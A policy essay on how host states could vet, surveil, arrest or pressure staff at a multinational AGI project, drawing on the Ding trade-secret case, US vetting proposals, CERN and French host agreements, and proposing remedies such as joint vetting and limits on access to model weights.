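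On 19 October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities tied to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in any of the five. The government did not need the espionage verdict to do this, because a law of January 2023 requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The State Department can act under that law without a trial or proof that a foreign government was involved.

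A post at an international laboratory would not have given Ding immunity, because copying an employer's files for a private start-up is no more an official act than the spying by the UN's Soviet staff was. But he would have been harder to prosecute. The access logs and the stolen documents would have been part of the laboratory's inviolable archives. American trade secret law also covers only information that has commercial value and is connected with a product or service sold across state or national borders. A public laboratory that sells nothing might have no trade secrets under this law, and its host state would then need another offence to charge.

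### The security case

Ding took the files while he had a legitimate job and an ordinary login. Firewalls do little to prevent this kind of theft. Someone who copied model weights the same way would have the model without paying to train it.

In March 2025 OpenAI recommended that the American government adopt and keep updating "personnel security controls", along with protection for model weights, and coordinate them with the leading laboratories and allied countries (quoted in an essay reposted by the blog The Greek Courier, 2025). AI companies are also building up their own defences. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, November 2026). The article also quotes the head of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, as saying that states target big technology companies "in the same way"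 as they target countries. Strider has an interest in saying so, but the Ding case makes it easy to believe that thieves will try.

It is less clear that vetting is the best answer. In October 2026, after an alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI, researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, that AI companies needed tighter controls on what employees can see. Ding's case also supports such controls. He had worked at Google for years before he started copying files, so a background check at hiring would probably have found nothing. A system that detected an engineer uploading hundreds of confidential pages to a private account might have stopped him in the first month.

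### Vetting and clearances in the United States

Staff of American AI companies who work on classified government contracts need a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret information. For other staff, the government has so far mostly offered to help companies vet their own people. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(c) requires the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. These partnerships are meant to secure the most advanced American AI and may include "assisting with personnel vetting".

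The 2026 memorandum does not explain how this vetting would work. Presumably the company would submit names, the agencies would search their files, and the company would decide how to respond. Trygve Lie was in much the same position with the UN's American staff, but from 1953 those staff could ask for a hearing. The memorandum provides for no hearing, and its final section states that it gives nobody any right they could enforce against the government. An engineer who lost a job offer this way might never learn why, and would probably have to sue without seeing the evidence.

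An export order of 12 June 2026 on models made by Anthropic, a leading American AI company, also covered foreign persons inside the United States, according to Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). American export law has long worked this way. It treats an engineer who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California as having exported it to the colleague's home country, unless the colleague has permanent residence or asylum. Such a rule can shut people out of their own team's work even if nobody has accused them of anything.

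Khawam and Schnabel argue for risk-based vetting instead, so that American laboratories can keep hiring the best researchers from abroad. This seems better, because nationality is a crude sign of danger and the laboratories depend heavily on foreign researchers. But it requires somebody to judge each applicant, mainly from intelligence files that the applicant cannot read.

The newest proposal is also the strictest. Reuters reported on 6 December 2026 that the NSA was considering a rule requiring people in the AI industry to hold a clearance for sensitive work on code-breaking. The story, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, also describes limits on commercial users' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the Reuters report, adds that the NSA would see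 significant findings first and has already shown the proposals to AI companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused such research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

The proposals come from two unnamed people and may change. The pauses matter more for now, because three companies stopped a line of research without any public order that they or their staff could challenge. VandeHei (2026) likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

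The secrecy is understandable, since a method for breaking common encryption would endanger banks, governments and private messages everywhere. But clearances normally go only to American citizens, so a clearance rule would exclude most foreign researchers from the work, however trustworthy they were.

An international employer would make more difference here than in the other cases. American export rules already make exceptions for some work of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency, so a treaty could add one for an international laboratory. The laboratory's head could refuse an NSA request to stop a project, and courts would have trouble enforcing an order against an organisation with immunity. But unless the treaty limited this power, the United States could still forbid its citizens to do the work without a clearance, as it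 once tried to control which Americans the UN hired.

### The task force of October 2026

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, and report to Trump and his chief of staff. A few days earlier, the heads of AI companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

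The announcement does not mention the staff of AI companies, but two members of the task force have powers over vetting in their main jobs. Clayton's office sets the government's rules on security clearances. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which decides what makes a person suitable for a federal job. They would be the obvious people to design a vetting scheme for AI companies if the government wanted one. Kupor's place has a simpler explanation, though, because under the June memorandum his office is to help recruit AI experts and organise a reserve of outside specialists whom the government can call on.

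Clayton's other duties matter more to a laboratory abroad. The June memorandum orders the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting intelligence on foreign AI technologies and policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. An international laboratory outside the United States could easily fit that description, and its staff would then be targets of American intelligence even if the United States were a member.

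### Europe

European governments do not seem to have targeted AI company staff specifically, but some general laws apply to them. The Dutch offence of 2025 protects advanced technologies, but it might not have applied to Ding, because prosecutors would still have had to prove a link to a foreign power. The wider background checks in the French bill on critical infrastructure could apply to AI data centres if France classed their operators as vital.

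The Dutch government also consulted in 2025 on a law to screen researchers and students before they work with sensitive technology at universities and research institutes. Such a law could affect an international laboratory without naming it, because a university researcher who fails the screening might never be sent to work there.

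## What a host state could reach at a multinational AGI project

Most of the AI researchers whom China and the United States now try to control work for companies. Several groups have proposed that governments build AGI together instead, which would bring many of the same people to a site in one country. The proposals give much more detail on who would control the machines than on who could vet, question or arrest the staff.

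### What the proposals leave open

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most concrete plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that states set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and host half of the computing power. One or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, would develop the models under contract.

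MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the project's data centres once AGI existed. He therefore proposes giving the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. His draft treaty offers no comparable protection for staff, and has no article on their legal status, immunity or vetting.

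His voting rules make this gap more serious. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but his list of major decisions includes no decisions about staff. The United States could therefore use its 52 per cent to accept American vetting rules on the project's behalf, or to waive somebody's immunity. Many of the people building the models would have no immunity at all, because they would work for the contractor.

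*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes that one or more companies, rather than an international organisation, develop AGI, and that investors and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. Each company would remain subject to the law of its home country, whose government could insist on vetting technical staff and on other measures against espionage. Bostrom would make it hard for that government to expropriate the company, partly by spreading data centres across several countries. A foreign government that bought shares would get votes and profits, but its citizens working in the company's offices would have no more legal protection than Linwei Ding had at Google.

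Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a European AI laboratory in *Building CERN for AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They advise against CERN's legal form because a treaty takes too long to negotiate. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create under its existing treaties to run research with governments and companies. The EU's supercomputing undertaking was operating ten months after it was proposed. The EU's protocol on privileges and immunities normally covers the staff of such bodies, so the laboratory's staff would probably have functional immunity.

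Petropoulos and colleagues also propose that in-house teams do sensitive research in a central facility, with outside partners getting access according to trust and security clearance. If AI became dangerous enough, a plan agreed in advance could bring in wider clearances and more vetting. In the EU each government normally clears its own citizens, so the host might have less say over foreigners than France has at ITER.

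A group that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants middle-sized powers to build advanced AI without depending on the United States or China. Its paper, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), proposes a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. It does not choose a legal form or discuss immunity or vetting. The group hopes to "call home" leading researchers, since 87 of the 100 most cited come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This would suit a host state, because a Canadian who returned to a site in Canada would be subject to Canadian power both as a resident and as a citizen.

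The strictest and oldest proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), describes a treaty organisation that alone could develop advanced AI, at a single secure facility in a politically neutral place. Its scientists would undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for revealing secrets. The paper does not specify who would carry out the checks or whether the scientists would have immunity. An international organisation has no prisons, so imprisoning anyone would depend on some state's courts, most likely the host's. If the scientists had immunity, the project might have to waive it before those courts could try them.

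### An invented project with 1,000 people

In this invented example, 1,000 people work at a project with one site in one host state. The project employs 300 of them as officials. Universities and national laboratories in the member states employ 500, and contractors supply the other 200, including chip technicians, cooling engineers and guards. One fifth of each group are citizens of the host state.

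The headquarters agreement follows CERN's agreement with Switzerland. Ten senior officials, including the Director-General, have diplomatic immunity, and none is a citizen of the host state. The table shows how many people the agreement protects and how many the host could lawfully reach.

| | Officials (300) | Institute staff (500) | Contractors' staff (200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immune from the courts for acts that are part of the job | 300 | 0, or 500 if they count as experts | 0 | 300 to 800 |
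| Host can look them up in police and intelligence files | 300 | 500 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Host can intercept their private messages | 290 | 500 | 200 | 990 |
| Host can refuse them entry or expel them | 240 | 400 | 160 | 800 |
| Host can arrest them off site for a private act | 290 | 500 | 200 | 990 |

Functional immunity would matter more here than at CERN, because the ordinary work of an AI laboratory can be an offence, for example under American export rules. The host's courts could not try an official whose job required explaining a training method to an Indian colleague, but they could try a contractor's engineer for the same conversation. It is unclear whether researchers from member institutes would have immunity, because they may not count as experts.

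The host could look up all 1,000 people in its files. It has the 300 officials' names from the staff list, and it holds visa applications from most foreigners in the other two groups and records on its own citizens. An AGI project would almost certainly follow ITER rather than CERN on vetting, because the other members would also want somebody to check for spies. A bad result could then keep any of the 1,000 off the site, including the host's own citizens.

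The host state could lawfully intercept the private messages of everyone except the ten people with diplomatic immunity, whose correspondence is inviolable. Messages on the project's own servers would be better protected because they would be part of its archives.

The host could refuse entry to the 800 foreigners or expel them. An entry clause like CERN's would cover 640 of them, the officials and invited researchers, so the host would need to rely on its security clause and contact the project to refuse or expel them. The other 160, who work for contractors, would probably have ordinary work visas. The host could not expel its 200 citizens, but it might be able to stop them from leaving the country.

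The figure for arrests assumes that staff leave the site. Police would need the Director-General's consent to arrest anyone on site. Outside the gate, they could arrest anyone except the ten senior officials for something unrelated to their work. They could probably also arrest the other 290 officials over their work, but a court would then have to stop the case unless the project waived immunity.

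### What a hold on one person is worth

CERN publishes its results, so a government that persuaded a CERN physicist to talk would mostly learn things it could soon read in a journal. An AGI project could not publish its most important results without giving them to the states and criminals it was trying to keep them from. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the laboratory release its models openly at first, then restrict access as the models become more dangerous.

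A researcher's memory is therefore valuable. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets instead of patents because they do not want to reveal crucial technical information. Many of these secrets, such as which training methods worked and which failed, can be explained in a short conversation. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and the computers for it $20.6 billion, though they warn that the figures are rough. A state that knew which experiments not to repeat could save a good part of that money.

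A host state could obtain the model through some of the staff. An engineer who moves models between data centres needs permission to copy the weights, and may hold a password, a hardware key and a phone that confirms each login. If police arrest the engineer at home, they can take the phone. The hardware key would be legally protected if it belonged to the project and the agreement protected the project's property everywhere, as CERN's does. But an intelligence service might prefer to hack the phone secretly and let the engineer keep working.

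A host could also recruit someone at the project as an informant. It has many ways to put pressure on a foreign resident, such as a spouse's work permit, a residence card due for renewal, or an old drugs offence that a prosecutor could still pursue. An officer could ask for a monthly conversation without ever mentioning these. The informant might report how close the next model was to completion, or what the other members' researchers thought of the host. Functional immunity would not help, because the host would not be prosecuting anyone.

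Finally, a host could remove somebody at a decisive moment. Suppose the head of safety testing is about to advise the members against deploying a model that the host wants to use. When they return from a weekend abroad, the border police refuse them entry because of a security objection. The project protests and could go to arbitration, but the members vote that Thursday, before an arbitrator could rule, and a less experienced deputy advises them instead.

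Such an absence would delay an experiment at CERN, but it could do much more harm at an AGI project, because AI may speed up AI research itself and make progress very fast. Forethought's plan puts great weight on being able to pause during that period, even for a few months. A dispute over the tester's entry could easily last longer than such a pause.

### Why a host might not simply seize the data centre

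Better staff rules, such as rules on researchers' visas, would not stop a host government that had decided to break the treaty openly and could bear the consequences. Such a government could send soldiers to the data centre to take the models, and it would not respect an official's immunity.

Most governments would hesitate to seize the project, because everybody would notice. Under MacAskill's plan, the other founders could turn off the data centres and refuse to help decrypt the weights. Some of them also supply essential equipment for making chips, which they could withhold. Foreign staff would probably refuse to work for the new owner.

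Pressure on individual staff has few of these drawbacks. The other members may never hear of it, and if they do, the host can describe it as an ordinary criminal inquiry, which it may be. The host can also target only the person who holds a credential or is about to give unwelcome advice, while the project continues and the host keeps the benefits of membership. In the early 1950s the United States influenced who worked for the UN mainly by sending Secretary-General Trygve Lie damaging information, without having to force its way into the building.

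Good protection against seizure makes the staff a more attractive target. If nine governments hold parts of the encrypted weights, a thief will look for the point where the whole model is in use. A model normally has to be decrypted, at least inside the chips, before it can run, so a thief has reason to target the people who maintain the machines that run it. A host that seized the building would also need those people to operate the systems inside.

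Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would have a further motive to pressure the experts who advise the members. It could decide most questions with its own votes, but the other founders could block it on major ones, including when to deploy a model. Pressuring the experts would be a way around that block.

### What France now grants

France recently put its terms for hosting international organisations in writing. It wants to attract more of them, so its terms are probably near the generous end of what a host would accept.

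The French foreign ministry's *Ordonnance no 2022-533* (2022) lets the government grant immunities by decree to a new organisation while the two sides negotiate a treaty. The decree can last 24 months, with up to 12 more if the treaty exists but has not yet taken effect. The organisation's premises, archives and correspondence are inviolable. Its officials have functional immunity, and the person who runs it in France has the immunities of a diplomat.

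The ordinance protects some outsiders from arrest better than it protects officials. Experts on mission, and people the organisation officially invites to take part in its work, have personal inviolability unless police catch them committing an offence. Inviolability normally means that police may not arrest or detain them. The drafters may have had the UN's similar rules in mind.

Under the ordinance, only the Director-General of the invented project would have diplomatic immunity, so French police could arrest the other 999 people off site. That number would fall to 499 if the 500 researchers from member institutes counted as invited participants. A court might object that the rule is meant for people who visit for a week, not those who stay for three years, but its wording sets no time limit. If the same rule had covered CERN in 2009, Hicheur could have argued that police had no right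 to arrest him at his family's home. France could then have asked CERN to waive his immunity, and CERN would surely have agreed.

The ordinance gives much less to associations and foundations, even those with several governments as members. Their ordinary staff get tax and immigration privileges but no immunity from the courts. The head has immunity only in civil cases, and only for official acts. If governments launched an AGI project in France as a foundation to save time, all 1,000 people could face prosecution for their work.

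The second text is a full headquarters agreement with the European Space Agency (ESA), which has 23 member states and is based in Paris. France promised that nobody may enter the agency's sites without the Director-General's permission, which officials may presume only in a fire or similar emergency (Gouvernement de la République française, 2023). The agreement also makes the agency's archives inviolable, including computer data and storage media, wherever they are and whoever holds them. At an AGI project, that wording would cover a copy of the model weights on a drive in an engineer's flat.

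The agreement also gives diplomatic immunity to many more people than CERN's agreement with Switzerland does. Everybody at the agency's grade A5 or above has it, except for traffic offences, unless they are French or lived in France for more than six months before taking the job. These exclusions would matter a good deal to an AI project. A senior Italian researcher recruited after a year at a company in Paris, for example, would have only functional immunity. The Ministère de l'Europe et des affaires étrangères' *Étude d'impact*, which accompanied the bill to approve the agreement, confirms that dual French nationals and permanent residents among the agency's 375 accredited staff have limited immunity.

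If France has to take a decision that might interfere with the agency's activities, it must consult the agency beforehand, through a joint committee that the foreign ministry chairs. At CERN, Switzerland can act first and consult afterwards.

France has still kept a good deal of control over who works at and visits the agency. It must let staff, experts and guests in and out "unless a reason of public order" prevents it, which leaves it room to refuse someone its intelligence services distrust. The agency must cooperate with the justice system and report each official's arrival and departure. The agreement's articles on staff do not require France to tell the agency when it arrests a staff member.

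The agreement also treats the agency's offices differently from the Guiana Space Centre, the launch site in South America. The agency must comply with French safety and security rules at the centre, and a separate agreement governs access and protection there. A host would probably treat an AGI data centre like the launch site and insist on its own security rules.

In April 2026 Senator Ronan Le Gleut reported that the agreement mostly confirmed the agency's existing immunities and added a tax advantage for staff. He also noted that the agency had just adopted a programme for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The senators still approved the agreement without changing the bill (Sénat, *Projet de loi autorisant l’approbation de l’accord*, 2026). This is modest evidence that a host can accept these immunities at an organisation that does security work, although the two sides had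 agreed the text before the programme existed.

The timing is less encouraging. The agency sent France a first draft in July 2017, and the talks stalled for a long time over income tax. The Senate voted almost nine years after that draft, but temporary protection under the ordinance lasts three years at most. ESA could wait because its founding convention already protected its staff. An AGI project would need its staff rules in the founding treaty.

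### Official status for all staff

If the hypothetical project made all 1,000 people officials, the number with functional immunity would rise from 300 to 1,000. Nothing else in the table would change, unless some of the new officials were senior enough for diplomatic immunity. The host could still vet the same people, intercept their communications, exclude them, and arrest them for private acts.

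The remedy is still worth having, because secrecy and export laws could make ordinary AI research a crime. It also ends the odd situation in which two people at neighbouring desks have different protection because they have different employers. But universities would not want to give up 500 researchers, and making every guard an international official makes little sense.

The project could get most of the benefit by securing functional immunity for everyone who works on the models, whoever employs them. This should not be hard, since France already gives such immunity to an organisation's experts and guests. The treaty should also give great weight to the Director-General's view on whether an act was part of the job, as the International Court of Justice did with the UN Secretary-General's view.

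### A joint vetting body

The case for vetting staff is at least as strong at an AGI project as at ITER, but a host state has its weakest records on foreigners, who would make up most of the staff. If each member state checked its own citizens and a joint body compared the results, the checks would be better and the host would lose its veto.

The main difficulty is trust, because a government that wanted to place a spy would certify that the spy was clean, as the Soviet Union would have done for Valdik Enger. Intelligence services are also reluctant to reveal their sources to other countries. Cooperation is easier among close allies, and MacAskill chose the five English-speaking founders partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. It would be far harder if China joined, as he hopes it will.

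A workable version would let any member, including the host, object to a candidate, but require it to show its reasons to a small panel with security clearance. The panel would include nobody from the objecting country or the candidate's own. If the panel could not decide, the candidate could start in a post without access to the weights. If the objector refused to show its evidence, the panel could ignore the objection. That would sometimes let in a spy whom one service had correctly identified, so the limits on access would have to be effective.

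People who are rejected would also need somewhere to complain. The French ordinance lets an organisation claim immunity in a dispute with an employee only if the employee has access to a fair and impartial procedure. The project could extend that rule to applicants and to researchers from member institutes.

### Notice to every member

The members could require the host to notify them all within a day whenever it arrested, detained, expelled or refused entry to anyone from the project. This would take almost no effort and would counter the main advantage of pressuring individual staff, which is that the other members may not notice. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a detained foreigner can already ask the police to inform their consulate, but this alerts only the person's own government and does not help citizens of the host state.

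Notifying the project of every background check would be less useful, because the project would already know that the host checked everybody. It would be better for the joint body to tell the members once a year how many people of each nationality had failed. If five of the six Korean applicants had failed and none of the 40 British applicants had, the members would ask why.

This remedy would not cover secret surveillance or informal approaches to staff. No state would agree to announce a wiretap while it was running, and an officer's request for a friendly chat with a researcher is not an arrest. The project could require its staff to report such approaches, as governments often require of people with security clearances, and promise not to penalize them for reporting. Some would still keep quiet, especially those with something to hide, who are also the easiest to pressure.

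### Waiver by the council

At CERN, the Director-General decides whether to waive an ordinary official's immunity. If an AGI project adopted the same rule, the host could put heavy pressure on the project's director, who would live on its territory and depend on its goodwill. A group representing all the members would be harder to pressure.

A vote to waive immunity would have to exclude the host, or at least require more votes than the host holds. Otherwise, under Forethought's rules, the United States could waive the immunity of any official its prosecutors wanted to try. Adding waivers to the list of major decisions would solve this. The French ordinance only lets the government ask for a waiver, so the members would be free to refuse.

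A council would be slow, and it might protect a guilty official for political reasons. It should therefore decide only cases about the project's work, such as an alleged leak or an illegal export. The Director-General could decide the rest. There would be few of these, because private acts have no immunity to waive.

### Two host states

CERN's site shows that two countries can host one laboratory. If the hypothetical project put 500 people in each of two countries, no more than about half the staff would be within reach of either host's police, and neither host could stop the work alone. An official who was afraid of one host could move to the site in the other country. The members could also compare how the two hosts behaved.

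Interception would probably get worse with two sites, however. Two intelligence services could reach the staff, and messages between the sites would cross a border, where the law often gives services more freedom. If the hosts were allies, they could share what they found. Two sites would also need more guards and cables, and more people would have keys. Hausenloy and colleagues considered a small network of laboratories as an alternative to the single facility they proposed, and accepted that it would make security and control harder.

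Having two host states would protect the project well against arrest, expulsion and seizure, but poorly against spying. The arrangement would work best if the two countries were not too close politically, though such countries would find it harder to agree on a treaty.

### Limits on what one person can reach

The project could also make each person less useful to a host. If 40 of the 1,000 people needed access to the weights, only those 40 would have it. They could use it only on site, with equipment that never left the building, so police who searched a home would find nothing that gave access to the weights. Copying a model would need approval from three people from different member states, at least one of them outside the host's territory, so the host would have to pressure all three, including someone abroad.

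The same approach works for decisions. Two people from different countries could know each safety test well enough to present it to the members, and the members could agree in advance to postpone a vote if the host detained or excluded either of them. A host that removed the head of safety testing would then delay the deployment it wanted.

This is the strongest remedy, because it does not depend on the host keeping a promise. It works equally well against another member, a foreign intelligence service or a thief like Ding. The project could adopt most of it without changing the treaty, and could then accept a somewhat weaker vetting system.

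But it cannot control what people remember. Hausenloy and colleagues propose dividing the research into compartments so that each scientist knows only part of it, and they concede that centralisation and secrecy could limit innovation. Researchers solve problems by talking to colleagues who work on something else. An AGI project that stopped these conversations would fall behind, but allowing them would mean that several hundred people each knew enough to interest the host.
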